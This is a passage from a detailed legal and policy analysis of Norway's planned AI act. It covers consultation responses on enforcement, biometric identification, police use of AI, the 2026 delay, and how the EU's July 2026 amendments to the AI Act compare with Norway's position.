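The bill also provides for coercive fines, which keep growing until the recipient obeys an order, unlike ordinary fines, which punish past breaches. Nkom considered coercive fines most useful where a system poses a serious risk that requires immediate action, or where a company has shown that it will not or cannot comply. TEK Norge supported them if supervisors first gave guidance and a reasonable chance to correct the problem. It suggested written guidance within 10 working days of a first breach and 30 days to correct breaches that companies report themselves. Nkom also planned to emphasise guidance at first, but a fixed right to 30 days would fit badly with the urgent cases where it considered coercive fines most useful.

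DFD proposed no criminal penalties. NIM agreed, partly because the bill merely refers to a complex EU regulation with little case law to explain it. A criminal provision has to make clear what conduct is prohibited, and such a reference might not be clear enough. NIM said that if the government did want criminal penalties, it should consider writing the prohibited conduct into the act itself. NIM also expected administrative sanctions to work at least as well in nearly all cases. The Penal Code may already cover some harmful uses of AI, such as spreading a deepfake of someone against their will.

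Juristforbundet did not want new criminal penalties for now either, but Nkom asked for a closer assessment. Nkom argued that the threat of prison affects senior managers personally, while responsibility can become diffuse in a large company that risks only a fine. It also recognised that the threat could make companies too cautious about useful technology. Tekna wanted DFD to consider criminal penalties for gross breaches. A narrow offence of deliberately using a banned practice could address both Nkom's concern and NIM's if the act described the conduct in full.

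### The continental shelf and the Norwegian terms

The bill would let the government extend the act to Svalbard and the continental shelf by regulation. Norway has to make this choice itself, because the EEA Agreement exempts Svalbard and, in the Norwegian government's view, does not cover the shelf.

Nkom leaned towards applying the act on the continental shelf but wanted further assessment. Norway does not have full sovereignty over the shelf, but under the law of the sea it has rights to the natural resources there and can apply its laws to activities connected with them, as it does with the Petroleum Act. Nkom warned that if the act did not cover the shelf, offshore operators could use high-risk AI without the safety requirements that apply on the mainland. Juristforbundet and Tekna also wanted the act to apply on the shelf, and Tekna wanted it to cover Svalbard too. Næringslivets Sikkerhetsråd,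 a security council owned by business organisations, preferred an approach tailored to the shelf.

The gap may be smaller than Nkom suggests. A developer that sells a system on the mainland or in the EU has to meet the Act's requirements wherever the customer later uses it. Leaving out the continental shelf would mainly affect operators' own duties, such as human oversight, and systems they build for their own use offshore.

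The comments on terminology concerned DFD's unofficial translation of the AI Act. Nkom wanted it to use the established terms of Norwegian product law, such as *teknisk kontrollorgan* for a notified body instead of the translation's *meldt organ*. Arnesen and colleagues objected to *idriftsetter* for "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system. In Norwegian IT contracts, *idriftsetting* usually means the single act of putting a system into operation, but a deployer is responsible for as long as it uses the system. They suggested *bruker* ("user") but conceded that readers might confuse it with the end user.

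TEK Norge pointed out that Norwegian uses *sikkerhet* for both "safety" (protection against accidental harm) and "security" (protection against deliberate attack). This could affect enforcement, because supervisors from different sectors might each read the word as their own field does. In its *Svar på høring av forslag til ny lov om kunstig intelligens (KI-loven)*, the Ministry of Defence also commented on the words for national security, military and defence, which help determine which systems the Act exempts.

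### The call for a ban on remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their participation, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The AI Act's ban covers only real-time police use in public places, so it does not apply to a shop that uses the technology on its customers, though the GDPR restricts such use.

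Datatilsynet called for a general Norwegian ban on remote biometric identification, regardless of purpose, according to Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*. It regards the technology as a serious intrusion into private life that may also affect freedom of expression and assembly. Forbrukerrådet (2025) was most concerned about commercial use, because companies could add biometric data to already detailed profiles and use them for targeted marketing. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet also supported a ban that includes commercial use. It explained that the technology often works less well on minorities because developers have trained and tested it on unrepresentative data. In its list of recommendations, however, the ombud mentions only real-time identification.

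The last sentence of Article 5(5) allows countries to adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification. Forbrukerrådet sees nothing in it that limits such rules to the police and the justice system. The wording supports this reading because it refers to these systems in general. But the rest of the paragraph concerns real-time use by the police, so an opponent could argue that the sentence has the same limit. Norway would have a second basis for stricter rules in Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which lets countries add their own restrictions on processing biometric data.

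DFD saw no need for new bans on police use of predictive profiling or real-time facial recognition in public, because it considered both practices illegal already. The Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights require a clear legal basis for intrusive surveillance, and the Police Act, the Police Databases Act and the Criminal Procedure Act do not provide one for either practice. Arnesen and colleagues largely agreed with this reading of the law but still wanted the bans in Norwegian legislation, for clarity. Datatilsynet expected borderline cases in which the police might be unsure what they were allowed to do.

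DFD's reasoning is sound for real-time facial recognition by the police. It does not resolve Forbrukerrådet's objection, because private companies do not need statutory authority in the way the police do. The protection also lasts only until the Storting gives the police a legal basis. By the end of 2025, the government was proposing a legal basis for a related method.

### Police use of AI on recordings

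On 21 November 2025 the Ministry of Justice proposed rules that would let the police use AI to identify people from recordings afterwards. The AI Act treats this use as high-risk but does not ban it. Article 26(10) sets conditions, including approval by a court or an administrative authority when the police search for a particular suspect. DFD had already proposed Norwegian safeguards in line with that article.

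The Ministry of Justice wanted to add a section 7b to the Police Databases Act that would let the police use the technology within the limits of the existing section 7, which requires the processing to be strictly necessary for its purpose. A new section 24-3 in the accompanying regulations would require prior approval of such AI systems. KK-utvalget (2026), the committee that oversees police surveillance of communications, welcomed a legal framework with the AI Act's level of protection.

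In Presseorganisasjonene's *Høring* (2026), the organisations of Norwegian editors, journalists and the press opposed the proposal in its current form. They were particularly concerned about journalists' sources. Someone who meets a reporter in public could later turn up in a search of video recordings, and that risk alone may keep sources away. They wrote that the ministry's paper did not discuss freedom of expression, although both the Constitution and the European Convention protect it. They wanted the government to study these effects before taking the proposal further.

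They also considered the legal conditions too vague. They wanted section 7b itself to include the tests of necessity, purpose and proportionality, and they wanted prior approval to be required by the act, which only the Storting can change. The ministry's paper mostly discussed facial recognition, but the proposed wording did not limit the police to facial recognition. The paper also did not describe the technology or set requirements for logging, and these omissions would make it hard for a court or supervisor to check a search afterwards. Datatilsynet and Tekna criticised the lack of an assessment of the privacy consequences.

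The sharpest disagreement was over crime prevention. The ministry found it "not entirely clear" whether the AI Act forbids using the technology to prevent crime, and chose not to limit the police to specified purposes. The press organisations wanted an explicit ban on preventive use and believed the proposal went further than the AI Act allows.

Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act is ambiguous. It limits each use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific crime, but under its ban on untargeted searches, a foreseeable threat of a crime is a sufficient link. That might permit a search connected with a concrete threat, but hardly general monitoring of people who might one day offend. The press organisations are right that the ministry should settle this in the Norwegian act, because otherwise the police will interpret the limits of their own powers.

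### Self-assessment and discrimination

The equality ombud's concern about self-certification, which Forbrukerrådet shared, centred on Article 6(3). This provision lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, whereas earlier drafts of the Act classified every such system as high-risk. The provider had to register the system and be able to show its reasoning to the supervisor, but no outside party had to check the conclusion first.

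TEK Norge wanted companies to actively use the same article, for instance for internal tools that improve the language of documents or sort data. It feared that companies would classify harmless systems as high-risk to be safe, since a wrong assessment could cost them up to €15 million even if they had acted in good faith. The article is narrower than the ombud's account suggests, because it excludes profiling. A tool that ranks job applicants by their personal characteristics would therefore remain high-risk.

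The ombud also used an example from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, to show how a system could perform as documented and still discriminate. A tool for detecting skin cancer might work better on light skin than on dark. It would still perform as documented if its provider stated that it is meant for light-skinned patients, or declared a lower accuracy for dark-skinned ones. Such a tool would often need an independent check as a medical device, so the example is more relevant to the limits of documentation than to self-assessment.

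Bias is also hard to test for, because the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act relaxed this for providers of high-risk systems, but the ombud found the exception too narrow. It covered only providers, and only before the system came into use, so it did not help an organisation that bought a system and later suspected discrimination. The ombud commented before the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

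Norway cannot rewrite Article 6(3), but it can act on several of the ombud's proposals without changing the regulation. Public bodies could require suppliers to build in protection against discrimination, and the Storting could specify that the public sector's existing duty to promote equality covers AI. Forbrukerrådet wanted common guidelines and joint purchasing agreements for generative AI, because a single public body has little power to demand information from a large technology company. These measures would not conflict with TEK Norge's wish for identical product rules.

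### The Council of Europe convention

In the same consultation, DFD proposed that Norway ratify the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Norway had signed in September 2024. The convention is separate from EU law. It requires states to ensure that people have information about AI systems that may significantly affect their human rights, and that they have a way to challenge decisions. NIM and the equality ombud supported ratification.

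DFD considered the AI bill sufficient to meet the convention's requirements. It argued that general administrative law largely provides any necessary rights in the public sector that the AI Act does not, because that law's rules on information and appeals apply whatever technology an authority uses.

Arnesen and colleagues disagreed because the AI Act mainly imposes duties on those who develop and use AI and gives few rights to the people affected. Its right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers most of the high-risk fields in Annex III but not the regulated products in Annex I. A patient whose treatment depends on an AI system approved as a medical device may therefore have no right under the Act to an explanation, or even to know that the system was involved. The convention does not distinguish between products and fields of use in this way.

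As DFD argued, general administrative law may fill part of this gap, but the researchers considered rights that people must infer from general rules too unclear and unpredictable. They asked DFD to review the legislation sector by sector and add rights where needed. The medical example supports that request, because the AI bill alone would not give the patient the missing information.

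## The delay of 2026 and the gap to the EU's deadlines

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (DFD) meant the AI bill to take effect in late summer 2026, close to the date when most of the AI Act would apply in the EU. According to the ministry, Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, announced in March 2025 that a draft would go out for comment before the summer. The draft went out on time and drew almost 150 responses. But the government had still not put a bill to the Storting by 2 August 2026, when the EU's transparency rules began to apply.

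The news agency NTB reported Tung's new timetable that day in the newspaper Dagsavisen. The government would send the EU's latest amendments out for comment in autumn 2026 and hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. Tung added that progress depended on negotiations with the EU over adaptation text and on the Act's incorporation into the EEA Agreement.

The EU's changes to the AI Act explain part of the delay. For the Norwegian act to take effect in late summer, the Storting would have needed the bill by the spring of 2026. But in May and June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the EU was still amending the regulation that the bill would turn into Norwegian law.

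The EEA negotiations were probably the harder obstacle. Norway could have amended its act later to follow the EU, but the Storting cannot give its consent until there is a Joint Committee decision, or at least a settled draft of one. In 2018 the Storting consented to the GDPR some weeks before the committee's decision. It could not do the same in August 2026 because Norway and the EU were still negotiating the adaptations.

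### What the EU changed in July 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules. Euronews (2025) reported that it would give organisations more time before the high-risk rules applied to AI that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for such uses were originally due to apply.

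Companies were waiting for harmonised standards, the technical documents they can follow to show that a system meets the Act's requirements. Many national authorities and certification arrangements were also late. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much, so they postponed the rules for uses listed in Annex III by 16 months and those for regulated products under Annex I by a year.

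The amendments also tightened the Act in one area. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it sells a tool intended to produce such material, or if its general image generator foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

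The most awkward change for Norway's negotiators is that the AI Office is now the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own or its corporate group's general-purpose model. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some uses in policing, finance and the courts. The Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records and seal rooms. It can impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

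Where national law requires a court to authorise an inspection, the court may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but it cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision. If these rules applied unchanged in Norway, they would limit Norwegian courts as well as supervisors.

Nkom would have less to supervise directly. If it suspected that a company's chatbot, built on the company's own model, broke the rules, it could ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office would have four months to tell Nkom whether it intended to act.

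Other amendments make parts of the 2025 consultation out of date. The proposed division of supervision included machinery among the products covered by the Act, but the EU has now exempted machinery from most of it. The Commission will write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU has also partly addressed Nkom's complaint about notified bodies. An organisation that certifies products under several EU product laws now needs to apply only once for designation under the AI Act.

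A new Article 4a more fully addresses the equality ombud's complaint about testing for bias. It allows organisations that use high-risk systems, and not only their developers, to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The safeguards include limits on access and deletion once the work is done. The delay postpones this permission as well as the Act's duties, so a Norwegian employer that suspects its hiring tool of discrimination cannot rely on the article until the Act applies in Norway.

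The ombud would gain less from the new Article 77. Bodies that protect fundamental rights now request documentation under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. In most Annex III cases the ombud would have to request it from Nkom, though it would keep any powers it has under other laws.

### The October 2026 consultation and the state of the negotiations

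Torgeir Micaelsen had succeeded Tung by mid-September. In *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, Haraldsen (2026) urged him to begin with a new national AI strategy. On 30 October the government opened the consultation Tung had promised on the EU's July amendments. Teige reports that Micaelsen says the amendments will help businesses develop and use AI safely, with simpler requirements and more opportunities to test products. According to the ministry's paper, the EU's reasons for the postponement were that standards, guidance and national supervision were taking longer than expected.

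Both of Micaelsen's points have a basis in the amendments. All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may now use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest companies. Employers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support that knowledge.

Developers of AI for regulated products such as medical devices may test it in real conditions before sale, as developers of Annex III systems already could. For products that the Act leaves largely to sector legislation, including ships' equipment, trains and cars, each country decides whether to allow such tests and must write its own framework if it does. Norway would therefore have to decide whether to allow them, which matters to its maritime industry.

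The consultation did not settle when Norway's act would come. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) carries a ministry note of 12 November, which states that the AI Act is not yet in the EEA Agreement and that the date for the Norwegian act is not final. As of 1 December, Europalov's separate page on the AI Act listed no Joint Committee decision. That page omits some steps, such as DFD's consultation of June 2025, so the ministry's note is stronger evidence.

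The November note covers a Commission regulation of 20 July 2026 that sets procedures for evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it formally opens a case. The ministry considers the regulation EEA-relevant and acceptable, but will assess any adaptations together with those for the AI Act. It expects little practical effect in Norway, which has few or no providers of such models. The negotiations therefore concern powers that the Commission might seldom use against a Norwegian company, although both sides care about the principle.

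The amending regulation must also be incorporated separately into the EEA Agreement. The EU marked it as EEA-relevant, so a separate dispute over its relevance is unlikely.

### The EU's dates and Norway's position

None of the EU's dates binds Norway before the Act enters the EEA Agreement. The table compares the dates in the amended Act with the position in Norway in early December 2026. "Missed" means the EU rules took effect while Norway had no corresponding act in force.

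| EU date | What applies from then | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty concerning staff knowledge of AI | Missed |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on national authorities and penalties | Missed; the government has chosen Nkom, but Nkom has no powers under the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and newly launched generative systems | Missed |
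| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems launched before 2 August 2026; the two new bans | Missed |
| 2 August 2027 | Every country must have an AI sandbox in operation | Possible; AI Norway is to host it |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring and education | Possible if an act takes effect in 2027 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products under Annex I | Possible with an act passed in 2027 |

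The first three dates come from the original Act. The July amendments added or moved the others.

An act passed in 2027 could therefore meet both high-risk deadlines, but the first, on 2 December, leaves little time. The Storting normally ends its session in June, so if the government presents the bill late in the spring, the vote may have to wait until autumn, a few weeks before the deadline. Supervisors would also need money, staff and regulations under the new act before they could enforce it.

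The Data Governance Act came before the Joint Committee more than two years after it began to apply in the EU. If the AI Act took as long, it would reach the Committee in spring 2027 counting from the first bans, or in autumn 2028 counting from the general start date of August 2026. The later date would fall after both high-risk deadlines. The government is giving the AI Act priority, but the adaptations the Act needs are harder and may cancel out any time gained.

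A late start could have a lasting effect on some products. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If Norway started after the EU, someone would have to decide whether the exemption covers systems first sold in Norway during the gap, and the adaptation text is the natural place to do so. Exempting them would leave more systems outside the rules, while refusing could impose the requirements on products already in use.

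### What applies in Norway meanwhile

Nkom cannot order a company to follow the AI Act or fine it for a breach. Its existing powers over telecommunications and radio equipment do not let it enforce the Act's rules on hiring tools or chatbots. The sector authorities also have only the powers that current legislation gives them.

Tung told NTB that the delay does not mean anything goes. Data protection law, the Penal Code and the Copyright Act apply to the development and use of AI. Datatilsynet can act if a company trains a system on personal data without a legal basis. A fraudster who clones someone's voice still commits fraud. Laws on discrimination, employment and consumer protection also apply when an organisation uses software to make a decision.

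Earlier work supports the government's description of Norwegian law as technology-neutral. In a letter to the Storting during the 2023–24 session, a minister reported a working group's finding that Norwegian law is mainly technology-neutral and applies whether or not someone uses AI. But the group also named possible gaps, including the marking of AI-generated content. The EU's duty to mark such content has since taken effect, and Norway has no equivalent. In the same letter, the minister described the AI Act as important for regulating AI components in transport, medical equipment and critical infrastructure, so the government did not regard general law as a full substitute.

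For example, the Act has banned employers in the EU from using AI to infer employees' emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. In October, *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) described the ban as coming to Norway "soon". Data protection and employment law restrict such monitoring in Norway by limiting surveillance and the use of sensitive data. But an employee or a supervisor there must argue from general tests of necessity and proportionality, while their EU counterparts can point to a ban.

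General law has a different weakness when it comes to intimate images. Criminal law is well suited to punishing a person who makes or spreads abusive material, but the EU's new ban also applies to a company that releases an image generator without reasonable safeguards, even before anyone misuses it. General law may cover that company in some cases, but much less clearly.

### A chatbot with users in Sweden and Norway

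Suppose a company in Bergen develops a customer-service chatbot and offers it under its own name in Sweden and Norway. The chatbot runs on a language model from an unrelated American company. It answers questions about orders and makes no decisions in any of the high-risk fields.

The AI Act already applies to the Swedish service. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, even if they are established outside the EU. The company must make clear to Swedish users that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and ensure that the generated text carries a machine-readable mark. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the company had until 2 December to add the mark if the chatbot was on the EU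 market before 2 August 2026, but that a chatbot launched later needed it from the start.

Swedish authorities would supervise the chatbot, because the AI Office's exclusive role does not cover a system built on an unrelated company's model. The maximum fine for breaching the transparency rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For smaller companies, the lower of the two is the limit.

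The AI Act imposes none of these duties on the Norwegian service. The company must still follow the GDPR when the bot handles names, orders or complaints, and Norwegian marketing law if the bot misleads customers. Datatilsynet or the Consumer Authority could take up such a case, but Nkom could not demand the notice or the mark.

The company will probably use one version in both countries, since a separate Norwegian version would save little. Its Norwegian customers would then see the same notice as its Swedish customers, but they could not insist on it under the AI Act. A competitor that sells only in Norway could leave the notice out.

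The difference would grow if the company later sold a tool for ranking job applicants. From 2 December 2027, the Swedish version would have to meet the full high-risk requirements. While the Act remained outside the EEA Agreement, the company would also count as a third-country provider and have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, an expense a Swedish competitor would not have.

### How much the delay costs

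For now, people in Norway lose less protection from the delay than the missed dates suggest, partly because the EU has postponed its own high-risk rules. Job applicants in Sweden, for example, do not yet have the protection of those rules either. Large AI companies also tend to sell similar products across Europe, so people in Norway benefit when those companies adapt to EU law. The loss is greatest where organisations, including public bodies, use AI only in Norway.

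Anti-discrimination law already gives a rejected applicant a basis for complaint, but the applicant may not know that an AI system ranked the applications or have any evidence of how it works. This is the main limit of technology-neutral law, which can prohibit a bad result without requiring anyone to keep the records that would reveal it. After 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules would require documentation and testing before a complaint arises. The equality ombud, Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), expects the act to improve the chances of preventing and uncovering discriminatory AI, although it criticises the rules on self-certification.

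Mery Zadeh of Lumenova AI argues in Digi.no's *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026) that many Norwegian businesses wrongly believe they can wait for an act in 2027. Zadeh notes that staff who use generative AI can already leak data or produce faulty material for decisions. Lumenova sells AI governance services, so Zadeh has a commercial interest in companies starting early, but the warning is sound for exporters and for anyone who processes personal data. The choice is harder for a purely domestic company. If it prepares now, it may pay for work that later guidance makes unnecessary, and if it waits, it may have only months to comply.

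There was also a case for waiting until the EU had finished its amendments. If Norway had applied the original high-risk dates in 2026, its companies would have faced requirements without the standards they needed, and the Storting would soon have had to change the law. That argument does not apply to the original bans or the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, because the EU left those in place. Norway could put equivalent rules into national law before the EEA negotiations end. This would protect people in Norway sooner, but only incorporation into the EEA Agreement can give Norwegian companies the status of EU providers and let Norwegian certification bodies approve AI systems for the whole market.
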